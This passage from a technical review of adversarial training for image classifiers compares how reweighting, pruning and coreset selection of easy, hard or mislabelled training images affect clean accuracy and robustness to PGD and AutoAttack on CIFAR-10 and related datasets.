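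This score selects nearly the same images as the measure based on average loss. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 between average loss and average error rate, and the error rate under attack is one minus the learning stability. Low-quality images also tend to be attackable. Dong and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction is usually smaller for these images. They looked at samples of them and judged that label noise alone does not account for them.

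A ResNet-18 trained with PGD and early stopping lost at most one percentage point of AutoAttack accuracy when up to 40% of the training images were removed from CIFAR-10, 60% from CIFAR-100 and 50% from Tiny ImageNet, starting with the lowest-quality images. Removing the same number of images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results when Dong and colleagues removed the worst 20%. They tested every model at 8/255 but trained some at 12/255.

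| Training | Clean, all images | Clean, 20% removed | AutoAttack, all images | AutoAttack, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 83.92% | 82.26% | 48.12% | 48.24% |
| PGD, ε = 12/255 | 76.08% | 77.85% | 48.95% | 49.22% |
| TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 81.73% | 78.16% | 48.18% | 49.35% |
| TRADES, ε = 12/255 | 76.56% | 73.53% | 45.40% | 46.85% |

The gains with PGD training are smaller than the usual variation between runs. TRADES gained 1.2 to 1.5 points of robust accuracy but lost at least three points of clean accuracy. This is a poor exchange, because Zhang and colleagues gained more than one point of robust accuracy (under PGD-20) for each point of clean accuracy lost just by strengthening the TRADES penalty. The same paper gives 48.58% elsewhere for TRADES on all images, which would cut the gain at 8/255 to about 0.8 points. Dong and colleagues treat removal as a way to study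 the data and advise against using it as a training method.

Pruning low-quality images had a much larger effect on the last checkpoint. Removing about 30% of CIFAR-10 with PGD training, or about 50% with TRADES, eliminated the gap between the best and last checkpoints. Removing images at random usually left the gap in place. Low-quality images therefore seem to cause most of the robust overfitting, but removing them has little benefit for anyone who already stops training early.

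The size of the network also affects the result. Dong and colleagues repeated the 20% removal with Wide ResNets of increasing depth, training at 12/255. The gain shrank as the networks got deeper and became a loss for WRN-34-10. This fits the idea that small networks lack the capacity to learn every image. On this evidence, though, training should give up the hard images, whereas the capacity argument for reweighting implies giving up the guarded ones.

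### Low-quality images also mislead PGD

Training on hard, low-quality images can make a network look more robust than it is if it is tested only with PGD. A ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored about two points higher against PGD than one trained without the lowest-quality 20% of images, even when the attack had 1,000 steps, but it had no advantage against AutoAttack.

Dong and colleagues suspect that the neighbourhoods of ambiguous images from different classes overlap, which gives the loss a complicated shape that is hard to maximise with PGD. To test this, they added 500 low-quality pictures of aeroplanes to 10,000 high-quality images. The gap between PGD accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy widened only slightly, and adding low-quality ships instead had a similarly small effect. Adding both groups widened the gap considerably, mostly for ships, but adding aeroplanes and horses together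 did not. These results support the overlap explanation, because pictures of aeroplanes and ships often resemble each other.

The finding also helps explain GAIRAT's results, because GAIRAT puts most of its weight on such images. In Dong and colleagues' test, a GAIRAT model scored 59.51% against ten-step PGD and 32.34% against AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score agrees with the earlier AutoAttack tests.

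### Do hard images make a network forget?

Dong and colleagues conjecture that fitting a few thousand odd images harms a large network because the network forgets robust features, the patterns that identify a class reliably and that an attacker can't easily remove. This harm isn't inevitable, since a large network could memorise each image separately.

Suppose a training image labelled "ship" shows a grey shape against a blue background. The image is so ambiguous that PGD can give it real features of an aeroplane, whereas a clear picture of a ship would still look like a ship after an attack. Training then teaches the network to classify those aeroplane features as "ship", which makes it worse at recognising aeroplanes. The problem grows as the network becomes more robust, because attacks on a robust network have to use features that belong to another class.

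To test the idea, Dong and colleagues took the best checkpoint of an adversarially trained network and trained it for 30 more epochs with targeted attacks. In one run, the attack pushed aeroplanes towards "truck" and all other images towards "aeroplane". Robust accuracy on aeroplanes was clearly lower than in runs that targeted cars or ships, while accuracy on the other classes was about the same. Robust accuracy on cars and ships also dropped when the attack targeted them. The differences were small when the extra training used only high-quality images.

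These results are consistent with the conjecture, but the experiment used thousands of attacks on one class, which normal training does not do. It also measured accuracy rather than the features. The steepness explanation also predicts a loss of robustness, though it doesn't explain why the targeted class should be affected most.

### Keeping hard images but asking less of them

If the damage comes from forcing the network to give an ambiguous image its official label, then relaxing that demand might work better than deleting the image. Liu and colleagues tested this by mixing the label with the network's own past predictions:

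$$t=\beta\,\mathbf 1_y+(1-\beta)\,\tilde t$$

Here $\mathbf 1_y$ gives the official class a probability of 1, and $\tilde t$ is a running average of the network's predictions on the perturbed image. With β set to 0.1, an image labelled "cat" whose running average is 20% cat and 70% dog has a target of 28% cat and 63% dog, so training no longer pushes the network towards full confidence in "cat". A truck that the network recognises with 95% confidence has a target of 95.5% truck, close to the official label's 100%.

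They applied this to a fast form of adversarial training that takes one PGD step per update and starts from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch. A 34-layer Wide ResNet reached 51.17% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 38 epochs, compared with 44.48% for the original method. They took that baseline from RobustBench without retraining it, so other differences may have contributed. Softer targets can also reduce overfitting on easy images, so the gain may not come from the hard images alone.

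A simpler variant keeps the labels and weights each image by the probability of its correct class under attack, so the hardest images get the least weight, the reverse of GAIRAT. The same fast method reached 46.15% with these weights. Liu and colleagues also used them to fine-tune a robust network on extra images. For CIFAR-10, the extra images were 500,000 labelled by another model. After five epochs, AutoAttack accuracy was 56.41% with the weights and 55.49% without them. Adding a TRADES-style penalty for differences between clean and perturbed outputs raised it to 56.99%. On SVHN, the weights alone added 0.5 points after five epochs and nothing after one.

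These gains are small, but unlike GAIRAT's, they hold under AutoAttack. Model-assigned labels are wrong more often than the original ones, so down-weighting hard images is more likely to help here than on standard CIFAR-10.

Two older methods that reduce robust overfitting also reduce the influence of hard images, without removing any. One gives each image its own perturbation budget, and Liu and colleagues found that harder images got smaller budgets, with a correlation of 0.88 between difficulty and budget. The other, self-adaptive training, blends labels with predictions and gives hard images less weight.

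### EasyCore and the size of the input gradient

Choosing images matters more when the subset has to be small. EasyCore, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, keeps the images with the lowest average input-gradient norm (AIGN):

$$\mathrm{AIGN}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\big\rVert_2$$

$\theta_i$ is the state of the network after epoch *i*. The gradient norm measures how fast the loss can rise as the image changes, which is what an attacker exploits. If an image's gradient norm is 2.0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at four checkpoints, its AIGN is 0.65. If another image's norm stays high, at 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1, its AIGN is 1.6, and EasyCore drops that image first.

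The norm is large where the network's output changes sharply with its input, and also where the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mislabelled images therefore tend to score high, and EasyCore removes them along with correctly labelled but difficult ones. The score takes one run of ordinary training, and the ranking can be reused for other networks, so it needs far less compute than the quality ranking, which takes ten adversarial training runs.

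Ramesh and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES at ε = 8/255 on subsets of different sizes. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy.

| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EasyCore | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, EasyCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.83% | 28.41% | 7.04% | 11.94% |
| 20% | 36.27% | 38.71% | 14.05% | 19.90% |
| 40% | 42.46% | 44.50% | 19.15% | 23.52% |
| 60% | 46.27% | 48.01% | 22.40% | 25.53% |

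EasyCore was more robust in every comparison, by 1.7 to 5.9 points, with standard deviations below half a point. Clean accuracy was also higher, except with 5% of CIFAR-10, so the method did not just trade clean accuracy for robustness.

Testing only against PGD-20 is a weakness, but it probably doesn't favour EasyCore, because random subsets contain more hard images, which inflate PGD accuracy. The missing baselines are a bigger problem. The published comparisons include no subset of the hardest images, which would show how much the results depend on the direction of the ranking. They also include no network trained on all the images, so they can't show that leaving images out makes a model more robust. In another team's tests, described below, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on all of CIFAR-10 scored 51.83% against a stronger PGD attack, almost four points above EasyCore's best result,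 although the training settings may differ.

The advantage over random choice also depends on the dataset and the size of the subset. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class selection from ImageNet, EasyCore beat random choice by 3.2 points with 5% of the images and by 1.9 points with 20%. With 40%, random choice did better, scoring 52.76% to EasyCore's 51.66%. Ramesh and colleagues give no standard deviations for these runs.

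They report larger gains, of up to seven points, for networks trained without any attack. But they tested those networks at 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, so the result is only weak evidence about robustness to attacks of the usual size.

### Coresets that favour neither easy nor hard images

A subset can also be chosen to stand in for the whole training set, whatever the difficulty of its members. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, choose a coreset *S* and a weight $\gamma_j$ for each of its images so that training on them pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on everything:

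$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\;\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_j+\delta_j,y_j)\Big\rVert$$

Suppose there are five images and two parameters. Three images have the gradient (3, 0), one has (0, 2) and one has (0.1, 0.1), so the total is (9.1, 2.1). A coreset of two can take one of the three identical gradients with a weight of 3 and the gradient (0, 2) with a weight of 1. Their sum is (9, 2), which misses the total by 0.14. Choosing the two images with the largest gradients would select two copies of (3, 0) and lose the second direction completely. Gradient matching therefore drops redundant images, whether they are easy images with gradients near zero or hard images that nearly duplicate one already selected.

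The gradients have to come from perturbed images. Dolatabadi and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. So one can run the attack, keep the perturbation fixed and differentiate the loss. The resulting gradient is approximate, because neural networks don't strictly meet the conditions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

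Finding the best coreset exactly is computationally infeasible, so the method uses a greedy search. The method attacks the whole training set once, chooses the coreset, trains on it for several epochs and then chooses again. Dolatabadi and colleagues report that this makes training two to three times faster, with a slight loss of clean and robust accuracy.

Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with a version of this method that chose a new coreset every 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the reselected coreset did better with small subsets, scoring 30.74% against EasyCore's 28.41% when both kept 5% of the images, and 40.26% against 38.71% at 20%. This may be partly because reselection trains on more data. Five different coresets of 5% can cover up to a quarter of the training set, whereas EasyCore trains on the same 5% throughout. With larger subsets EasyCore did better, by 0.3 points at 40% and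 two points at 60%.

On CIFAR-100, the reselected coreset scored four to eight points lower than EasyCore and did worse than random subsets at every size above 5%. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the hard images that reselection adds back. They also ran the method without its usual warm start, a period of training on all the images, and this may have made its early selections worse.

### Pruning to save time

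*Less is More* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses two selection rules to speed up training. One matches gradients in the way just described. The other selects images that should lower the loss on a held-out set of perturbed images. Both reselect images every 20 epochs, and neither selects directly for easy or hard images.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs with TRADES. The pruned runs used 30% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100. BulletTrain, the method by Hua and colleagues, keeps all the images but uses fewer attack steps on those it classifies as already robust or too hard to learn.

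| Method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Speed-up | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, full attack | 49.06% | 1 | 23.39% | 1 |
| BulletTrain, all images | 47.93% | 2.2 | 23.85% | 2.2 |
| Gradient matching | 42.19% | 3.0 | 20.42% | 1.9 |
| Held-out loss | 41.61% | 3.4 | 20.57% | 1.9 |
| Gradient matching with BulletTrain | 41.94% | 4.8 | 20.17% | 3.7 |

In Li and colleagues' AutoAttack results, pruning lowered robust accuracy in every case, by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. It also did so with MART. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that pruned training can match or exceed the robust accuracy of full training. Training for 200 epochs narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.9 points with gradient matching, partly because the network trained on all the images became less robust in the longer run.

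On CIFAR-100, BulletTrain was faster and more robust than either pruning rule alone, so using fewer attack steps reduced robustness less than removing images did. The results also include AutoAttack tests of BulletTrain, which Hua and colleagues had tested only with PGD. Under AutoAttack, it remained robust with TRADES but lost 3.2 points with MART on CIFAR-10, where PGD had shown an improvement.

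Li and colleagues did not test random subsets of the same size. Their results show how much time pruning can save and how much it reduces robustness, but not whether either selection rule is better than choosing images at random.

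## On which datasets, models and conditions does prioritising help or fail?

Few experiments change one condition at a time, and most of these measure robustness only with PGD. They suggest that prioritising attackable points works least well on very small networks and badly labelled data. In other settings, results depend largely on how training treats the remaining points.

### Network size

If limited capacity were the reason to prioritise attackable points, small networks should gain the most from doing so. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* found that GAIRAT raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 over standard adversarial training for all three networks tested, which were a small CNN with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, VGG-13 (a 13-layer network without shortcuts) and ResNet-18. The small CNN was less accurate than ResNet-18 but overfitted less,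 as expected of a network with less capacity to memorise.

The paper presents these results as curves and does not compare the size of the gain between networks, so we can't tell from them whether the gain comes from saving capacity or from reducing overfitting. Two other teams each used AutoAttack to test GAIRAT on both ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's deficit was 11.6 points on ResNet-18 and 8.2 on the Wide ResNet in one team's tests, and 15.0 and 9.6 in the other's. GAIRAT did more harm in the smaller network, the opposite of what we would expect if prioritising helped by saving capacity.

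Results with milder weights on the TRADES penalty fit the prediction better, since MAIL and VIR both gained more on ResNet-18 than on a Wide ResNet. At least for VIR, the difference could also come from the baselines. The ResNet-18 baseline used a weaker penalty than the Wide ResNet baseline, so VIR strengthened the penalty more on the smaller network.

Kim and Wang tested the opposite treatment on CIFAR-10, using two much smaller networks. Their method, SENSE-AT, uses weaker attacks on attackable images when the threshold *c* is higher. Both networks had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, but the larger had four times as many channels in the fully connected layers.

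| Network | Test | Standard | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | clean | collapsed | 57.9% | 64.1% | 67.4% |
| Smaller | PGD-100 | collapsed | 25.9% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| Larger | clean | 49.1% | 61.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Larger | PGD-100 | 31.5% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The smaller network collapsed under standard adversarial training at all three learning rates tried, but slightly weakening the attack prevented this. The larger network could train against the full attack, and weakening the attack reduced its robust accuracy from 31.5% to 27.6%. With 1,000 test images, that difference is only about two standard errors, but the drop at higher thresholds is clear. Weakening the attack on attackable images therefore seems to help robustness only when the network would otherwise learn nothing.

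Kim and Wang also trained four narrow ResNets with *c* = 0.7. PGD-100 accuracy rose from 26.5% for ResNet-20 to 34.3% for ResNet-56, which has about three times as many parameters. They describe all four as more than half as robust as a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, which scored 55.4%, but ResNet-20 falls just short of half. They did not train these networks with the full attack, so the results don't show whether SENSE-AT was better than the full attack at each size.

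Dong and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in their pruning experiments, where removing the hardest images helped their shallower Wide ResNets but not the deepest.

### Dataset and number of images

GAIRAT's results under PGD looked even better on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. During standard adversarial training on SVHN, robust and clean test accuracy both fell late in the run. GAIRAT reduced this overfitting and improved both, whereas on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy. But under AutoAttack, it still lost almost ten points on SVHN.

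With ResNet-18, GAIRAT lost between a fifth and a third of the baseline's robust accuracy under AutoAttack on all four datasets. The drop ranged from 5 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet to 15 on CIFAR-10, but baseline accuracy also differed between datasets. The proportion lost did not clearly depend on whether a dataset had 10, 100 or 200 classes.

CIFAR-10 also has more training images per class (5,000) than CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (500), so comparing these datasets can't separate the effect of more classes from that of fewer images per class.

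The coreset experiments by Ramesh and colleagues varied the number of images within each dataset, which gives a rough way to separate the effect of scarce data from that of the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, keeping the easiest images beat random choice by 4.6 points with an average of 250 images per class, but by only 1.7 points with 3,000. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was 4.4 points with 200 images per class and 3.1 with 300. The two datasets gave similar results at similar numbers of images per class, which suggests that scarce data matters more than the number of classes. A likely reason is that a class needs some typical examples before unusual ones become useful. However, these tests used PGD-20, and their subsets also differed in total size.

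Attack strength could matter as much as the dataset. Standard adversarial training on SVHN always failed when ε exceeded 16/255, which *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* attributes to perturbed images crossing into other classes. But the paper varied ε only for standard training and kept it at about 8/255 when training and testing GAIRAT, so it doesn't show whether weighting becomes more useful against stronger attacks.

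### The strength and timing of the weights

On CIFAR-10, stronger weights (a lower λ) and a shorter burn-in each raised GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy. On SVHN, the settings tested improved both accuracies.

The burn-in experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because in a 100-epoch run, a shorter burn-in also means training with unequal weights for longer, and possibly at a higher learning rate. Delaying the weights while keeping the number of weighted epochs constant would separate these effects.

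The shape of the learning-rate schedule mattered less. The paper trained a ResNet-18 variant for 200 epochs under four schedules, applying weights only in the second half, and GAIRAT reduced robust overfitting under all of them. But this result, like those for λ and burn-in, was measured with PGD-20. In the AutoAttack tests of VIR, the weights that gave the highest PGD accuracy were not the most robust. Choosing λ by PGD-20 accuracy could therefore select the setting whose robustness PGD overstates most.

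An appendix to the GAIRAT paper describes an experiment with AutoAttack. It builds on robust self-training (RST), which applies TRADES to CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images labelled by another model. The modified version, GAIR-RST, replaces the TRADES penalty with

$$\omega\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{PGD}}+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{C\&W}}$$

Each term measures how much one attack changes the model's output. An attackable image has ω close to 1, so the model trains mainly on its PGD perturbation, while a guarded image has ω close to 0, so the model trains on its Carlini–Wagner perturbation instead. The two weights add to 1, so the guarded image keeps its full weight in training.

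GAIR-RST reached 59.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for RST with the same network type and extra images. Clean accuracy was 89.36% for GAIR-RST and 89.69% for RST. This is the closest the paper comes to a fair AutoAttack test, and it shows no real gain or loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prioritising attackable images, because GAIR-RST also trains on Carlini–Wagner perturbations and RST doesn't. Still, the usual sharp drop in accuracy under AutoAttack did not occur when guarded images, which are harder to attack, continued to influence training.

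### Wrong labels

GAIRAT gives a large weight to images with a low step count, κ. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a low κ is also a sign of a wrong label. The team, which included all six GAIRAT authors, acknowledges that GAIRAT implicitly assumes correct labels.

In one experiment, 20% or 40% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were replaced with random wrong ones. With ordinary training, the network at first fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones, but by epoch 100 it had memorised both. With adversarial training, a large gap remained between how well the network fitted the correct labels and the wrong ones.

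Zhu and colleagues attribute this to what they call a smoothing effect. A mislabelled image usually has many correctly labelled images around it. Adversarial training makes the model give the same answer everywhere near each of those images, which leaves little room for a small region of the wrong class. To check this, they sampled 100 points around each mislabelled CIFAR-10 image and measured the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy stayed high with adversarial training and fell sharply after epoch 60 with ordinary training. The adversarially trained model never became confident in the wrong labels, so an attack needed few steps, if any, to make its prediction differ from the given label.

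The same κ can therefore justify a high weight or a low one, depending on how many labels are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of mislabelled images and 20% of correctly labelled ones have a κ of at most 1. Mislabelled images then make up about 4% of the images in that κ range if 1% of the dataset's labels are wrong, and about 53% if 20% are wrong.

| Share of all labels that are wrong | Share of low-κ images with wrong labels |
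|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 40% | 75% |

On a carefully labelled dataset, most low-κ images would be correctly labelled but difficult. If 20% of the labels were wrong, a method that put nearly all its weight on low-κ images would put more than half of its weight on mislabelled ones. Zhu and colleagues instead suggest using κ to filter out likely errors, and find that it can do this at least as well as the loss.

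κ can't distinguish all mislabelled images from other difficult ones, though. Zhu and colleagues report that it also picks out rare, untypical images, which may be worth learning. Random label changes probably make the task easier as well, because an aeroplane labelled "frog" looks nothing like a frog. Human errors tend to involve classes that resemble each other, so those images should be harder to tell from correctly labelled images near the boundary. The method might also weaken its own signal: if large weights eventually force the model to fit a wrong label, κ will rise and the image will no longer look suspicious.

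Adversarial training can create label noise even when the original labels are correct. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that a perturbation can distort what an image shows while its label stays the same, and links this noise to robust overfitting. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also links robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of noisy labels. Both suggest changing the labels of perturbed images rather than only their weights.

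However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *NoiLin* that it may be worth deliberately adding wrong labels during adversarial training. This is compatible with the case against up-weighting mislabelled images, because noise spread thinly over the training set could discourage memorisation, whereas GAIRAT would concentrate training on the mislabelled images.

### Ambiguous images and images beyond the model's capacity

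Some correctly labelled images lie so close to the true border between two classes that a small perturbation changes their true class. Kim and Wang's theory handles these images by using the Bayes classifier, the ideal classifier that always predicts the most probable class, to limit the attack. A "sensible" attack may not push an image across the Bayes classifier's boundary, and it leaves an image unperturbed if the Bayes classifier's prediction already differs from the image's label.

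The Bayes classifier is provably the best possible defence against perturbations that leave an image's most probable class unchanged. If the model has enough capacity to represent that classifier, accuracy and robustness to these perturbations no longer conflict. Attackable images near a true class border would still be used in training, but only with perturbations of this kind.

In practice nobody knows the Bayes classifier, so SENSE-AT uses the current model's confidence instead. The paper's example of three clusters that no straight line can protect shows the problem. The Bayes classifier draws a curved boundary that keeps nearly all the points safe, so under the theory nearly all the attacks would stay at full strength. But the model's confidence doesn't distinguish a truly ambiguous point from one that the model lacks the capacity to protect, so SENSE-AT weakens the attack on both.

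In the simulation, SENSE-AT with *c* = 0.9 produced the nearly vertical line rather than the sloping one that protects two of the clusters. Weakening the attack kept training stable and preserved clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness.

The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10 with a large network. SENSE-AT had a clean accuracy of 90.96% and a PGD-100 accuracy of 49.14%, while TRADES had 84.92% and 55.40%. Kim and Wang did not test with AutoAttack. Weakening the attack on difficult images may still be a good choice when clean accuracy matters most.

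### Which images serve accuracy and which serve robustness?

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, separated these two goals. They scored each image by a running average of the probability that the model gives the correct class under attack:

$$r_t=\alpha\,r_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(\tilde x_t)$$

Here α controls how slowly the average changes, and $\tilde x_t$ is the perturbed image in epoch *t*. They call the 30% of images with the lowest scores accuracy-crucial and the 30% with the highest scores robustness-crucial. These are roughly what this report calls hard and guarded images, respectively.

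They applied the same division to the CIFAR-10 test set and compared seven training methods, including GAIRAT and MART. Robust accuracy was around 15% on the hard images and around 80% on the guarded ones. The methods differed mainly in their clean accuracy on hard images and their robust accuracy on guarded ones, so a method that gives too little weight to guarded images could lose a lot of robustness.

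The main experiment used a ResNet-18 variant trained with TRADES, and changed one coefficient for one group after epoch 50, when the learning rate first dropped. The default coefficients were 1 for the clean loss and 6 for the robustness penalty.

| Images | Coefficient changed | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard 30% | clean loss | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | raising it improves clean accuracy but causes severe robust overfitting |
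| Guarded 30% | clean loss | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | little effect |
| Hard 30% | robustness penalty | 4, 6, 8 | lowering it gains clean accuracy at a small cost in robustness |
| Guarded 30% | robustness penalty | 1, 6, 18 | raising it gains robustness at a small cost in clean accuracy |

Increasing the penalty on hard images affects the model more than the same increase on guarded images. Ge and colleagues had to triple the penalty on guarded images to get changes comparable to those from a one-third increase on hard ones. But the extra penalty on guarded images added more robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost. This contradicts GAIRAT's assumption that the model has little more to learn from guarded images.

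They then gave every image its own penalty according to its rank. With a range from 1 to 15, the hardest image gets a penalty of 1, the middle one 8 and the easiest 15. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this gave higher PGD-20 accuracy than TRADES at the same clean accuracy. Raising the upper end of the range from 10 to 20 also reduced the decline in robust accuracy late in training.

Ge and colleagues varied the overall strength of the penalty and compared whole trade-off curves, so a uniformly stronger penalty can't explain the gain. This makes their comparison better than the ones for MAIL and VIR. Its weakness is that the curves use only PGD-20 as the test attack.

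They did use AutoAttack when they tested the same idea in single-step training, giving guarded images larger steps and hard images smaller ones. The table shows means over three runs for FastAT, which starts from a random perturbation, and GradAlign, which also keeps gradients near each image pointing in similar directions.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, equal steps | Clean, ranked steps | AutoAttack, equal steps | AutoAttack, ranked steps |
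|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FastAT | 76.13% | 89.22% | 38.94% | 37.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | GradAlign | 75.96% | 76.50% | 38.41% | 40.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | FastAT | 48.47% | 61.29% | 16.93% | 16.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | GradAlign | 48.65% | 49.78% | 17.03% | 17.38% |
| Tiny ImageNet | FastAT | 34.72% | 61.03% | 9.64% | 11.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet | GradAlign | 35.54% | 53.36% | 11.28% | 12.61% |

With GradAlign, both accuracies rose on all three datasets. The FastAT results are harder to interpret because FastAT is prone to catastrophic overfitting, so the baseline figures come from a checkpoint saved before it overfitted. Ranked steps prevented this overfitting over 100 epochs, which is useful in itself, but some of the large gain in clean accuracy may come from training for longer. Ge and colleagues also tuned the range of step sizes for each comparison, and the average step may have differed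 from the baseline's.

### The least robust classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *Combining Adversaries with Antiadversaries in Training* cites earlier findings that adversarial training introduces severe unfairness between classes and that giving each class its own perturbation budget reduces this unfairness. The paper conjectures that the unfairness arises partly from attacking images that should not be attacked. For images with noisy labels, it proposes perturbations that lower the loss, which would reduce those images' influence.

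An example from Kim and Wang shows how minimising the average can sacrifice a class. Points lie evenly across a unit square. The left half belongs to a rare class, which makes up 10% of the data, and the right half to a common class. The attacker can move each point by 0.1.

| Position of the boundary | Robust error, common class | Robust error, rare class | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the true border | 20% | 20% | 20% |
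| 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 4% |

Moving the boundary into the rare class's region greatly reduces the overall error but doubles the error on the rare class, which now contains all the points that fail under attack. Giving failing points more than nine times the weight of the others would push the boundary back towards the middle, at least until points from the common class began to fail too. In this case, prioritising attackable points would protect the rare class but lower average robust accuracy.

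The classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so differences in robustness between them must have another cause, such as similarity. The GAIRAT paper plotted a robust ResNet-18's outputs for 1,000 training images per class and found that cats and dogs overlapped more than cats and ships. GAIRAT would presumably move weight from ships to cats and dogs. This might help if the model hadn't finished learning the boundary between cats and dogs. But if perturbed cats and dogs do overlap, more weight on both would worsen a conflict that the model can't resolve. The paper reports only averages over all classes, so we can't tell from its results whether GAIRAT helped or harmed the weakest class.

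### What happens to the other points

The table brings together the conditions and the strength of the evidence for each.

| Condition | Treatment | Direction of effect | Attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network too small for the full attack | weaker attack on attackable images | prevents collapse | PGD | good for tiny networks |
| Network just large enough | same | clean accuracy up, robustness down | PGD-100 | fair, 1,000 test images |
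| ResNet-18 instead of a Wide ResNet | GAIRAT's weights | greater loss of robustness | AutoAttack | fair, two teams but two sizes |
| SVHN | GAIRAT's weights | gain under PGD, loss under AutoAttack | both | good |
| Few images per class | keep only easy images | larger advantage over random choice | PGD-20 | fair, indirect |
| Stronger or earlier weights | GAIRAT's weights | PGD accuracy up, clean accuracy down on CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | weak as a sign of real robustness |
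| Many wrong labels | high weight for low κ | concentrates training on errors | none | good that κ finds errors, indirect on harm |
| Guarded images | larger TRADES penalty | better trade-off | PGD-20 | fair |
| Single-step training | larger steps for guarded images | robustness up with GradAlign | AutoAttack | fair, one team |
| Weakest class | high weight for attackable images | unclear | none | theory only |

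Many of the contradictions can be explained by how each method treats guarded images, the ones it does not prioritise. GAIRAT almost removes them from the loss and does badly under AutoAttack. VIR keeps a minimum weight for them, GAIR-RST trains on them with a different attack, and BulletTrain still gives them two attack steps. All three stayed close to or exceeded their TRADES-style baselines under AutoAttack. A model may need only a little training on guarded images, but with almost none it seems to lose robustness it had already gained.

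Neglecting hard images has milder effects. Removing the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 hardly changed robust accuracy, and Ge and colleagues improved the trade-off by reducing, but not removing, the penalty on hard images. Training on the hardest fifth alone failed completely. These results make sense if guarded images teach the model the robust features of each class and hard images mostly refine them.

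VIR strengthens the TRADES penalty most on vulnerable images, while Ge and colleagues strengthen it most on guarded ones, and both report gains over TRADES. Neither removes any images, so the treatment of the remaining points can't explain why opposite priorities both seem to work. VIR's gains held up under AutoAttack, but VIR lacks a full comparison at equal clean accuracy. Ge and colleagues made that comparison, but tested multi-step training only with PGD-20. Training the same network once with each ranking, at the same average penalty, and comparing the two runs on clean and AutoAttack accuracy would show which ranking is better, or whether the ranking matters.
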